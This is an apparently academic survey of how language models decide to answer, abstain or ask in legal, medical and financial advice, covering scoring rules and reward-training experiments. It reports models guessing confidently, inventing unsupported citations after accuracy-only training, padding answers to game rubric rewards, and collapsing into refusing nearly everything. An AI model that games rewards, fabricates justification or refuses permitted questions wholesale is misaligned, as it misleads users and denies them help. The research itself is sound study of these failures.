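Missing sources can explain why a model doesn't know a case, but not why it names one anyway. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) distinguishes these two problems. It asked 21 models for the exact authorities cited in real judgments, and nearly all the answers were wrong. Instructions to abstain made some models invent fewer citations, but the models still supplied almost no correct ones. Better databases would address the lack of knowledge but not the habit of answering regardless, which also appears in the medical and financial tests.

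Poor communication has been offered as an explanation for the failures in medicine, but it isn't specific to medicine. The tenant doesn't know that her location matters, just as the patient doesn't know that his morning tablets matter. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal tasks, most strong models scored higher on exam questions than on consultations, which require them to work out what the user wants and organise the facts. This may be the legal version of the gap that Bean and colleagues found, though only a trial with real people could confirm it. If the gap exists in all three fields, they share a cause that lies partly outside training.

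The models' reliance on risk tolerance is the hardest result to explain by a cause common to all three fields, because the models had the other facts and still gave them little weight. Financial writing often links risk tolerance to the share of a portfolio held in stocks, so a model could have learned to rely on it in pretraining. Preference training could also encourage this, since clients who call themselves aggressive may like advice that matches that description. Neither finance study compared training stages, so both explanations remain possible.

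Even when models show the same habit across fields, correcting it may take knowledge of each field. In *FinRiskAtlas*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replayed 680 moments from professional financial reviews and had models decide whether to proceed or request more evidence. Models that requested evidence more often did not necessarily request the right evidence. An assistant could learn from medical conversations to ask questions and still not know to ask the saver about his debt.

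Differences between tests can look like differences between fields. Demir also tested Qwen3-8B, which wrongly chose "none" on 58.1% of the legal questions that had a right answer, whereas the Qwen models in MedAbstain's human review almost never abstained. But the two tests worded the option and the instructions differently, and Demir read the answer from the model's probabilities, so these results don't establish that Qwen models abstain more readily in law than in medicine.

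### A study that could separate the causes

No one appears to have tested the same models, at the same stages of training, on matched questions about missing information in all three fields. *Chinese Decision* (2026) comes close, testing one family of decision models repeatedly during training. Between the first and last tests, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 87% to 89% in medicine, from 54% to 68% in law and from 64% to 74% in finance. The same training helped much less in medicine, perhaps because accuracy there had less room to improve. But these figures measure only how often the model decided correctly, so they don't show whether it noticed that a fact was missing.

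A better study would test the model released after each training stage of an open series such as Tulu 3. Researchers would write questions in sets of three, one for each field, with the same structure. For example, a drug dose might depend on kidney function, a filing deadline on the court and a tax bill on the place of residence. Each question would have a complete version, a version without the deciding fact and a version without the source that contains the rule. Researchers would keep the instructions and answer format the same and select questions so that the models did equally well on the complete versions in each field.

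The main measure could be the share of complete questions a model answers outright, minus the share of incomplete questions it answers outright. A perfect model would score 100 points. A model that always answers or always abstains would score zero, so the measure would not reward blanket caution. If a model answers about half of the incomplete questions, detecting a ten-point difference in that rate between two fields would take roughly 400 such questions per field. Comparing changes between training stages would probably take more.

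If training is a shared cause, the score should fall at the same stage in all three fields. If missing sources are the main problem in law, restoring them should help much more there than in medicine or finance. The researchers would then train a separate copy of the model to handle incomplete questions in each field and test each copy on the other two fields. Higher scores in the untrained fields would be good evidence of a shared habit. If the copies abstained more often in those fields but scored no higher, that would mean only a reluctance to answer had carried over.

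The last part would need volunteers to play a patient, a tenant or a saver in the same cases and describe their situation to the assistant in their own words, as in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The researchers would record which facts reached the model and which parts of its advice the volunteers used. If volunteers left out as much in the legal and financial cases as in the medical ones, poor communication would be a problem in all three fields, and developers could not solve it by correcting the model's medical knowledge.

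## Does scoring that credits abstention change what models do?

If exam-style tests lead models to guess, a test that penalizes wrong answers should make them guess less. A model shown the scoring rule may abstain when it is unsure, and a developer who ranks candidate models by the new score may release a more cautious one. Most of the experiments examine how models respond to the rule, and they use trivia or exam questions instead of requests for advice.

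### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score p − (1 − p)L by answering. That beats abstaining when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on the reject option. It is the formula used earlier for the tenant and the back patient, with the gain set to 1 and the value of the alternative set to 0.

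The table applies it to the two imaginary models from earlier, one of which guesses on the 40 questions it can't answer and gets 10 right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Score of the guesser | Score of the abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

The two models tie at a penalty of one-third because the threshold for answering is then 25%, exactly the guesser's success rate on those 40 questions. The rule still rewards guessing when the guesses are right often enough. If the guesser had got 24 of the 40 right, it would have scored 68 at a penalty of 1 and beaten the cautious model.

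A test can also credit abstentions instead of penalizing errors, by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This ranks models in the same order as the corresponding error penalty. For example, giving 0.75 points for an abstention is equivalent to deducting 3 points for a wrong answer.

### Printing the rule in the question

A hidden penalty can change how models rank, but it doesn't give a model a confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state in the test question how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. Their version adds a line instructing the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below, say, 75%, and stating that an abstention earns 75% of a point.

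In February 2026, four leading models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first unaided and then with the earlier consistency check, which makes a model abstain when two of its own answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the unaided score first and the score with the check second. At L = 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
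|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check cut GPT-5's right answers from 49% to 42% and, judging by the scores, its wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%. For this model and the other three, a developer would reject the check based on accuracy alone but adopt it based on the penalised score.

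With the penalty, models score better using the check even when they never see the scoring rule. Showing the rule has a separate effect on models without the check. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it gained from the check alone. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that only right answers counted, so it had been withholding some answers it could get right.

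At L = 0, abstaining earns nothing and so can't raise a score. For that column, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers, so the gains there reflect the value of a second attempt rather than the check. The check also takes about three calls to the model, compared with one for an unaided answer, and the scores aren't adjusted for the extra calls.

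At higher penalties, stating the rule was not enough. In all cases but one, Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Yet at L = 3 and L = 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, which is what a model earns by never answering. If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its score is

c(a − t) / (1 − t)

so a negative score means that its answers were right less often than the threshold requires. For example, a model that answered half the questions at a threshold of 75% and got 70% of them right would score −0.1.

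This experiment is good evidence about incentives because it shows which version of a model a developer would prefer under each score. It doesn't show that any developer has changed its choice.

### A threshold or an invitation to abstain?

A model might abstain more after reading a scoring rule because it compares its confidence with the rule's threshold, or just because the wording reminds it that abstaining is allowed. In a single-author preprint, Moon tried to separate these explanations using the same four small open models he had tested for overconfidence. For the main comparison, he gave 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of these models, three from different stages of each model's training.

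At a 75% threshold, these models abstained on an average of 20% of questions when told the rule. Moon then added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

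Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold did.

| Wording at a threshold of 75% | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Rule plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Raising the threshold had little effect even on models whose abstention rates were well below 90% and had room to rise. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 points. The 12 main versions also abstained more often than they needed to. A model that gave almost all its answers less than even odds would be right to abstain at every threshold, but Moon used a better estimate of each answer's chance of being right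 and calculated that these versions could have answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50% and got 71% of those right.

Some decisions were inconsistent with the rule whatever the models' confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless the threshold itself changes the model's confidence. Without the added line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40.1%.

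Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. Moon also showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. He measured their response to the threshold on a scale where 1 is a sharp switch at the right point and 0 is no effect. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. A gradual but sensible response would also score well below 1, and some models relied partly on their own estimates instead of the supplied ones, but 0.037 is close to no response. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

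A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model to follow it. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a realistic probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%.

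However, the conversion did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the system answered too many questions at a 75% threshold and scored worse than a model that never answers. A hospital that fitted such a system to exam questions would therefore need to check it again on patients' questions.

### Larger models

Moon's results may not apply to the assistants most people use. On a version of SimpleQA, his small models scored below zero at high thresholds, as the four leading models had. But the small models did not abstain detectably more when the threshold rose from 75% to 90%.

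Other tests suggest that size is not the whole explanation. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced RiskEval, which puts a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and records whether the model answers. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam. The penalty went up to 100, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

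The models also reported how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%. It continued to answer, and when Wang and colleagues applied the rule to its stated confidence, only about 26% of its decisions matched.

Applying the rule to the stated confidence afterwards improved every model's score on that exam. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But none of the ten models reached zero, because their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 points. Better decisions would help such a model only if its confidence also became more realistic. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind"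 when the prompt states a penalty.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer connection between confidence and abstention. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options, and measured how confident the models were in the options they chose. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the other predictors they tested, including features of the question's wording and how easily outside sources could answer it.

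Researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the model's average activity on questions it had answered with high confidence minus its average on those it had answered with low confidence, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to other questions. Adding it made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, but it comes from one model, which was warned in its prompts that some questions might have no right answer.

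Models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain and still apply the wrong threshold. Moon reports that the models Kumaran and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the rule should have answered nearly all the questions.

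The studies used different models, questions and instructions, so it is hard to say why models responded to the threshold in some studies and not in others. Whether the instructions stated a threshold or a penalty is probably not the main reason, because a small check by Kalai and colleagues found similar results with both. Moon cites an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the researchers separated answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected scores. The models may be able to do each step but fail to combine them when a single prompt asks for all three.

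Prompts can improve abstention without new training. The prompts in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models for their confidence, stated the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and urged truthfulness and humility. A smaller share of the models' answers were then false, and the models still answered questions they would have got right. Because the prompts combined several ingredients, the improvement can't be attributed to the stated payoffs alone.

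According to Moon, the models Zong and colleagues tested responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Part of that difference is reasonable. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and abstaining earns A points, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being correct is above (A + L)/(1 + L). Starting from a penalty of 1 and no reward, adding half a point to the reward raises this threshold from 50% to 75%, while adding half a point to the penalty raises it only to 60%.

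### Who uses such scores?

Some developers and testing companies already publish scores that deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.6. This score gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. The researchers consider this threshold better than the usual one of zero but not suitable for every question.

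Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the same penalty in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Ravikumar reports that when Jackson and colleagues introduced the test's index in 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. The other 33 would have scored at least as well by leaving every question blank. All four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored above zero with the same penalty, but the two tests use different questions, so this doesn't show that models have improved.

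An overall score can also hide a model's weakness in the field where someone needs advice. A model that scores 0.30 on history questions and −0.10 on legal ones has a positive average, but a tenant with a legal problem would be better off if the model declined all legal questions. Separate results for law, medicine and finance would be more useful to her than the average.

OpenAI argues that adding a few tests that credit abstention is not enough and that the main accuracy-based tests must also change. Ravikumar agrees, and wants leaderboards to also report abstention rates and calibration. He points out that a new score can affect which models developers release but doesn't determine how serious an error is once a model is giving medical or legal advice. If a developer chose a model with a better net score over a more accurate one, that would be evidence of a direct effect on releases, but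 the publication of the net score and the index doesn't show that any developer has done so.

### Scoring advice

People asking for advice don't say how sure the assistant should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests, which don't specify this either, are more realistic in that respect. A developer could put a confidence threshold in the system prompt, but RiskEval and Moon's experiments suggest that it would have little effect on many models. A model could also learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions scoring, which would improve its test results but still give a tenant asking for legal advice the same confident guess.

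No single penalty suits all advice either. In the earlier examples, the threshold was 17% for the tenant with no other help and 99% for the man with the sore back. A net score with a 50% threshold is too strict for her and far too lenient for him. The highest penalty in RiskEval matches his 99% threshold, but even at that penalty the models answered most of the difficult questions.

Two wrong answers to the same question can do different amounts of harm. If an assistant gives too late a deadline for a court filing, the user may lose the case, whereas too early a deadline only makes them hurry. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests could hide the penalty for a wrong answer and set it separately for each question, to see whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be. They warn that assessing different harms is difficult. Doctors and lawyers would probably have to set the penalties,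 and they wouldn't always agree.

Large penalties also require very accurate answer keys. Ravikumar cites a review by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, and in 57% of its virology questions. If every such error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that knew everything would have an accuracy of 93.5%, but at a penalty of 9 it would score only 0.35 out of 1. On the virology questions, it would score higher by leaving everything blank, even at a penalty of 1.

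Deciding what counts as an abstention is also a problem. "Probably 14 days, but check locally" is part answer and part warning, and Kalai and colleagues accept that their three grades are too simple for such hedges. In Moon's experiment, a language model graded 20% of one model's replies as abstentions, but a rule that counted only explicit abstentions in the first sentence found 1%. Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with one definite answer and leaves partial answers and conversations for later work.

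Grading answers only as right, wrong or an abstention leaves out much of what makes professional advice good. A list of deadlines for the most likely places would help the tenant, but graders might give it any of the three grades.

A clarifying question is even harder to score. In the earlier example, the assistant's chance of giving the tenant the right deadline rose from 50% to 90% once it knew where her flat was. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing immediately earns zero on average. Saying "I don't know" also earns zero, and so does asking where the flat is if the grader treats the question as an abstention. The answer that follows the question would earn 0.8 on average. To credit that answer, the test would have to supply the location in response to the question and score the second reply.

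## Can models be trained to abstain at the right time?

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has little effect on many models, but developers can also build the penalty into training. The model then receives a lower reward for a wrong answer than for an abstention on every training question, whether or not the prompt includes scoring rules. Most experiments with such rewards use small open models and factual questions, though a few cover law and medicine.

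### Rewards for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use a very simple reward:

r = +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

These are the same points as in Anthropic's net score, so answering scores higher than abstaining, on average, when the model has a better than even chance of being right. During training the model writes several replies to each question, and a reply becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If one of four replies is right, one abstains and two are wrong, the average is −0.25, so the abstention becomes more likely. If two are right, one abstains and one is wrong, the average is 0.25, and the abstention becomes less likely.

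For comparison, the same models were also trained with an accuracy reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, the set of factual questions that supplied the training data. The abstention figures come from subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

| Training | Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
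| None added | No | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy reward | No | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Abstention reward | No | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| None added | Yes | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy reward | Yes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention reward | Yes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without documents, the abstention reward reduced wrong answers by almost two-thirds and right answers by 1.4 points. The accuracy reward produced the most right answers in both settings, but it almost eliminated abstention.

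Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. When the models were given documents, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% as the reward increased, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They prefer a reward of zero because it gives the largest gap between right and wrong answers, but that measure also values an abstention at zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, at 51.6 compared with 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of zero.

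### Rewards for honest confidence

An assistant can also answer and state how sure it is, which leaves the decision to the user or to a rule outside the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model give a probability q that its answer is right, and reward it with

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

Here 1[correct] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

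p² − (q − p)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. The first term grows with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Real chance of being right | Claims 100% | Claims 50% | Claims the real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

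An accuracy reward would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 in these three rows, whatever the model claimed. Under the new reward, bluffing barely reduces the model's reward when it is nearly certain but reduces it a lot when it is guessing.

The squared penalty has an upper limit, which keeps the model from scoring better by being wrong on purpose. Another standard way to score forecasts, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, has no such limit. If it replaced the squared penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn exactly zero.

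Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Accuracy was 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from an ordinary accuracy reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after accuracy training. On six other question sets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after accuracy training and 0.40 before any training. With a gap of 0.21, a model that claimed to be 80% sure might be right about 59% of the time, which is too large an error for a question about drug interactions.

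Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the accuracy-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward had a gap of 0.09 even without that reasoning.

The model was well calibrated but still weak at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer to HotpotQA questions, it assigned higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Any rule that withholds low-confidence answers would therefore withhold many right ones too.

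### Missing facts and missing knowledge

An assistant may be unable to answer because it doesn't know the rule or because the user left out a fact. *Abstain-R1* rewards these cases differently. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

| Reply | Question has an answer | Question lacks a needed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
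| "I don't know", with the missing fact correctly named | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right when a question has an answer. A bare "I don't know" is then the better choice only if the model is at least 83% sure that a fact is missing. If it can name the missing fact, 60% is enough. This scoring would help in the tenant's case, where the assistant scores highest by pointing out that the deadline depends on where the flat is. It would do little to discourage guessing at an obscure tax rate, because a wrong guess scores better than "I don't know" on any question that has an answer.

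The paper reports that the trained model, with 3 billion parameters, became competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions without losing its ability on answerable ones. During training, another small model checked whether the trained model had named the right fact. To use the method on professional advice, a developer would need such a checker and a reference answer for every question.

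Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the TruthRL reward to the difficulty of each question. They take the share p̂ of the model's attempted answers that were right and add

λ(1 − 2p̂)

to the training signal for each abstention, with λ normally set to 1. If the model attempted six answers and got one right, each abstention gains 0.67. If it got five right, each abstention loses 0.67. The adjustment changes sign at 50%, so it doesn't move the point at which abstaining pays. It strengthens the push on either side.

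The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 656 questions and tested it on the AbstentionBench collection, using a score that counts both missed and needless abstentions. The method beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 question sets. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the results come from a single training run and the method would win at least 17 comparisons about 36% of the time if each were a coin toss. The method worked with λ set to 0.5 or 1, but both abstention and accuracy collapsed at 0.3, so a developer who tried only 0.3 would have concluded that it failed.

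### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

A developer can also leave abstention out of training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* proposes training the model only for accuracy. As in Moon's experiment, a confidence estimator outside the model then scores each answer, and only answers that score above a cut-off are released. The best estimator overall was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and is trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

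The researchers compared the probe with three kinds of abstention training on three models and three sets of factual questions, always at the same coverage. The share of answers that were wrong averaged 1.5 points lower with the probe than with TruthRL, and the probe did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, where the difference averaged 5.05 points. On the two ordinary assistants, TruthRL was better by 0.30 points.

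The TruthRL models were no better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered than a strong estimator that compares the meanings of several answers sampled from the untrained models. The untrained models would have got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong, and 84.6% of those on which the estimator abstained. TruthRL's lower error rate came from answering more questions correctly.

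An outside cut-off is also easier to adjust. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with the three abstention rewards that Wei and colleagues had used, coverage moved by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, the model trained with the highest reward for abstaining answered more questions than the one trained with the lowest. This conflicts with the steady rise in abstentions that Wei and colleagues found. The results may differ because their models had documents to consult and the retrained models did not. With an outside cut-off, the same model could be given a stricter threshold for questions about doses than for questions about deposits.

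A drawback of the method is that accuracy training often made the model's own signs of confidence less informative, especially in Llama. The probe remained informative because the researchers refitted it after training.

### Law and medicine

In law, the problem may lie in the reward model as well as in the assistant. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that score answers can recognise when the supplied documents don't support an answer. On a general set of paired replies, 14 ordinary models and several specialist reward models did only slightly better than chance. Most rewarded brevity more reliably than they recognised a justified refusal. An assistant trained with such a scorer would have almost no incentive to abstain.

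To build legal training data, the researchers took 100 expert questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They matched each question with ten passages, which sometimes included the one that answers it. Four models wrote replies, and another model labelled them. When the answering passage was missing, any abstention ranked above any attempted answer. When it was present, any attempt ranked above an abstention, and attempts were ranked against each other by support from the passages, correctness and completeness. This produced 1,220 pairs of replies, each with one ranked above the other.

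The researchers used direct preference optimization to retrain several models on these pairs and on general ones. The results depended heavily on length. If refusals are much shorter than answers, a model can learn to choose by length without reading the documents, so they added examples that balanced the lengths. The best mixture improved the models' choices between legal replies by up to 25.6 points. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved by 16.2 points on questions about American housing statutes.

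These gains are in how well a model picks the better of two replies. The researchers did not train an assistant with the improved scorers, so an assistant's advice might improve less than the scorers did. The labelling rule would also cause trouble in practice, because a list of deadlines for the most likely places would probably count as an attempted answer and lose to a bare refusal.

The medical study shows that rewarding a model only for correct answers can lead it to make more unsupported claims. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, list its evidence with citations and then answer exam questions. After supervised fine-tuning, its average accuracy was 69.6%, and 16.5% of its claims had no citation or cited a source that didn't support them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised accuracy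 to 74.6% and the share of unsupported claims to 31.8%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to answer from memory and fill in the justification afterwards.

They then made the accuracy reward conditional:

reward for accuracy = 1[correct] × 1[every claim has adequate support from its own citation]

A correct answer now earned no reward for correctness if any of its justifications was invented. The full reward also favored well-supported claims, relevant searches and fewer searches. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy stayed at 75.1%. A similar condition could give an assistant credit for telling the saver what a fund returned only if the fund's own documents gave that figure.

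The model still answered every question, so the study concerns false support, not abstention. The study also relied on one automatic checker to give the reward and another, GPT-5.5, to measure the result. But the comparison matters because the model became both more accurate and less trustworthy, and an exam score would have shown only the gain in accuracy.

### When training backfires

The simplest failure is a model that abstains on nearly everything. An older method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" for each training question on which 256 sampled answers were all wrong. Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions and then tested it on school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before the training. Such poor transfer is not inevitable, since the TruthRL model, trained on the same kind of factual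 question, abstained on only 2.7% of the mathematics problems and got 84.6% right.

Reinforcement learning can also collapse. If every reply the model samples for a question is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward. None scores above the average, so the model gets no signal to try answering again, even if it could have learned the answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* cites Che and colleagues, who attribute such collapses to this kind of vanishing signal and argue that the training process itself produces them.

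Training with a stated threshold might keep a model's abstention rate adjustable. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user gives a threshold t and an abstention scores 2t − 1. Answering then has the higher expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, it remains hard in practice to change a trained model's answer rate through the prompt. A model trained on thresholds of 50% and 75% could easily treat 99%, the threshold that the man with the sore back needs, as just another high number.

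A model can also keep its score up by leaving things out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded long answers only when every sentence had support. On Qwen3 4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the points a good answer needed fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model's factual claims fell from about 19 per answer to 9. Rewarding only the required points raised coverage but lowered support, and just 10% of Qwen's answers were then fully supported. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and relevance improved both support and coverage on both models, though the gain in support was much smaller than with the first reward.

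Rubric rewards for medical advice can fail even more badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics that award points separately for each criterion met. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

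Adding up the scores is the weak point because easy criteria can make up for a missed important one. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as the right decision about urgency, and the model can include the reminder every time. The researchers showed this before any training by editing answers to 300 cases and rescoring them. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

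Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If an answer has an even chance of meeting each of two other criteria in a group, meeting the third earns on average only a quarter of the group's points. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the detailed score to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, which was still far below the untrained model's. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers kept the physicians' score above the untrained model's, so reinforcement learning was not the safest choice here. Model judges gave all these scores, and clinicians might have scored the long answers higher or lower.

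### What the reward experiments imply about cause

The TruthRL comparison is good evidence that an accuracy reward can cause a model to stop abstaining, because the starting model, questions and training method were the same and only the reward for abstaining changed. A developer who wants more abstention can therefore get it by changing that reward, at least on factual questions.

That doesn't prove that the same reward caused the guessing. Before the experiment, Llama already gave wrong answers to 44.5% of the CRAG questions when it had no documents. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned it on ordinary pairs of questions and answers, without a reward, and abstention again fell to zero. Because two different kinds of training produced the same failure, the success of a new reward can't show which of them was responsible in a commercial assistant. In the Tulu 3 models, abstention on questions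 with missing context had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

The evidence against preference training is weaker here. Wei and colleagues tested a version of it on four sets of questions without documents. On average, Llama's abstentions rose from 14.8% to 21.5%, although it also got fewer questions right, and Qwen's stayed at about 16%. The accuracy reward cut both below 1%. This is only one example, on questions with short factual answers, and raters who dislike "I don't know" could have pushed the result the other way.

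The original cause of the failure to abstain still matters after a developer has found a reward that works. If example conversations taught the assistant to answer every question, later training on similar examples could undo the abstention training, so the developer would have to change the examples as well as the reward.

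## Can rewards over whole conversations teach models to ask?

The abstention rewards in the previous section score one reply at a time. A clarifying question scores badly because the user benefits only in the next reply. If the assistant asks the tenant where her flat is, a rater who doesn't see the next reply has to compare a question with a finished answer that includes a deadline and a draft letter.

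### What a question is worth

Suppose raters score the immediate answer 0.7 and the question 0.3 (these numbers are invented). As in the earlier example, the immediate answer is right half the time, and asking first raises that to 90%. The extra exchange takes some of the tenant's time and patience, which counts as a loss of 0.1.

| First reply | Raters' score | Right in the end | Cost of asking | Value of the whole conversation |
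|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a deadline | 0.7 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks where the flat is | 0.3 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

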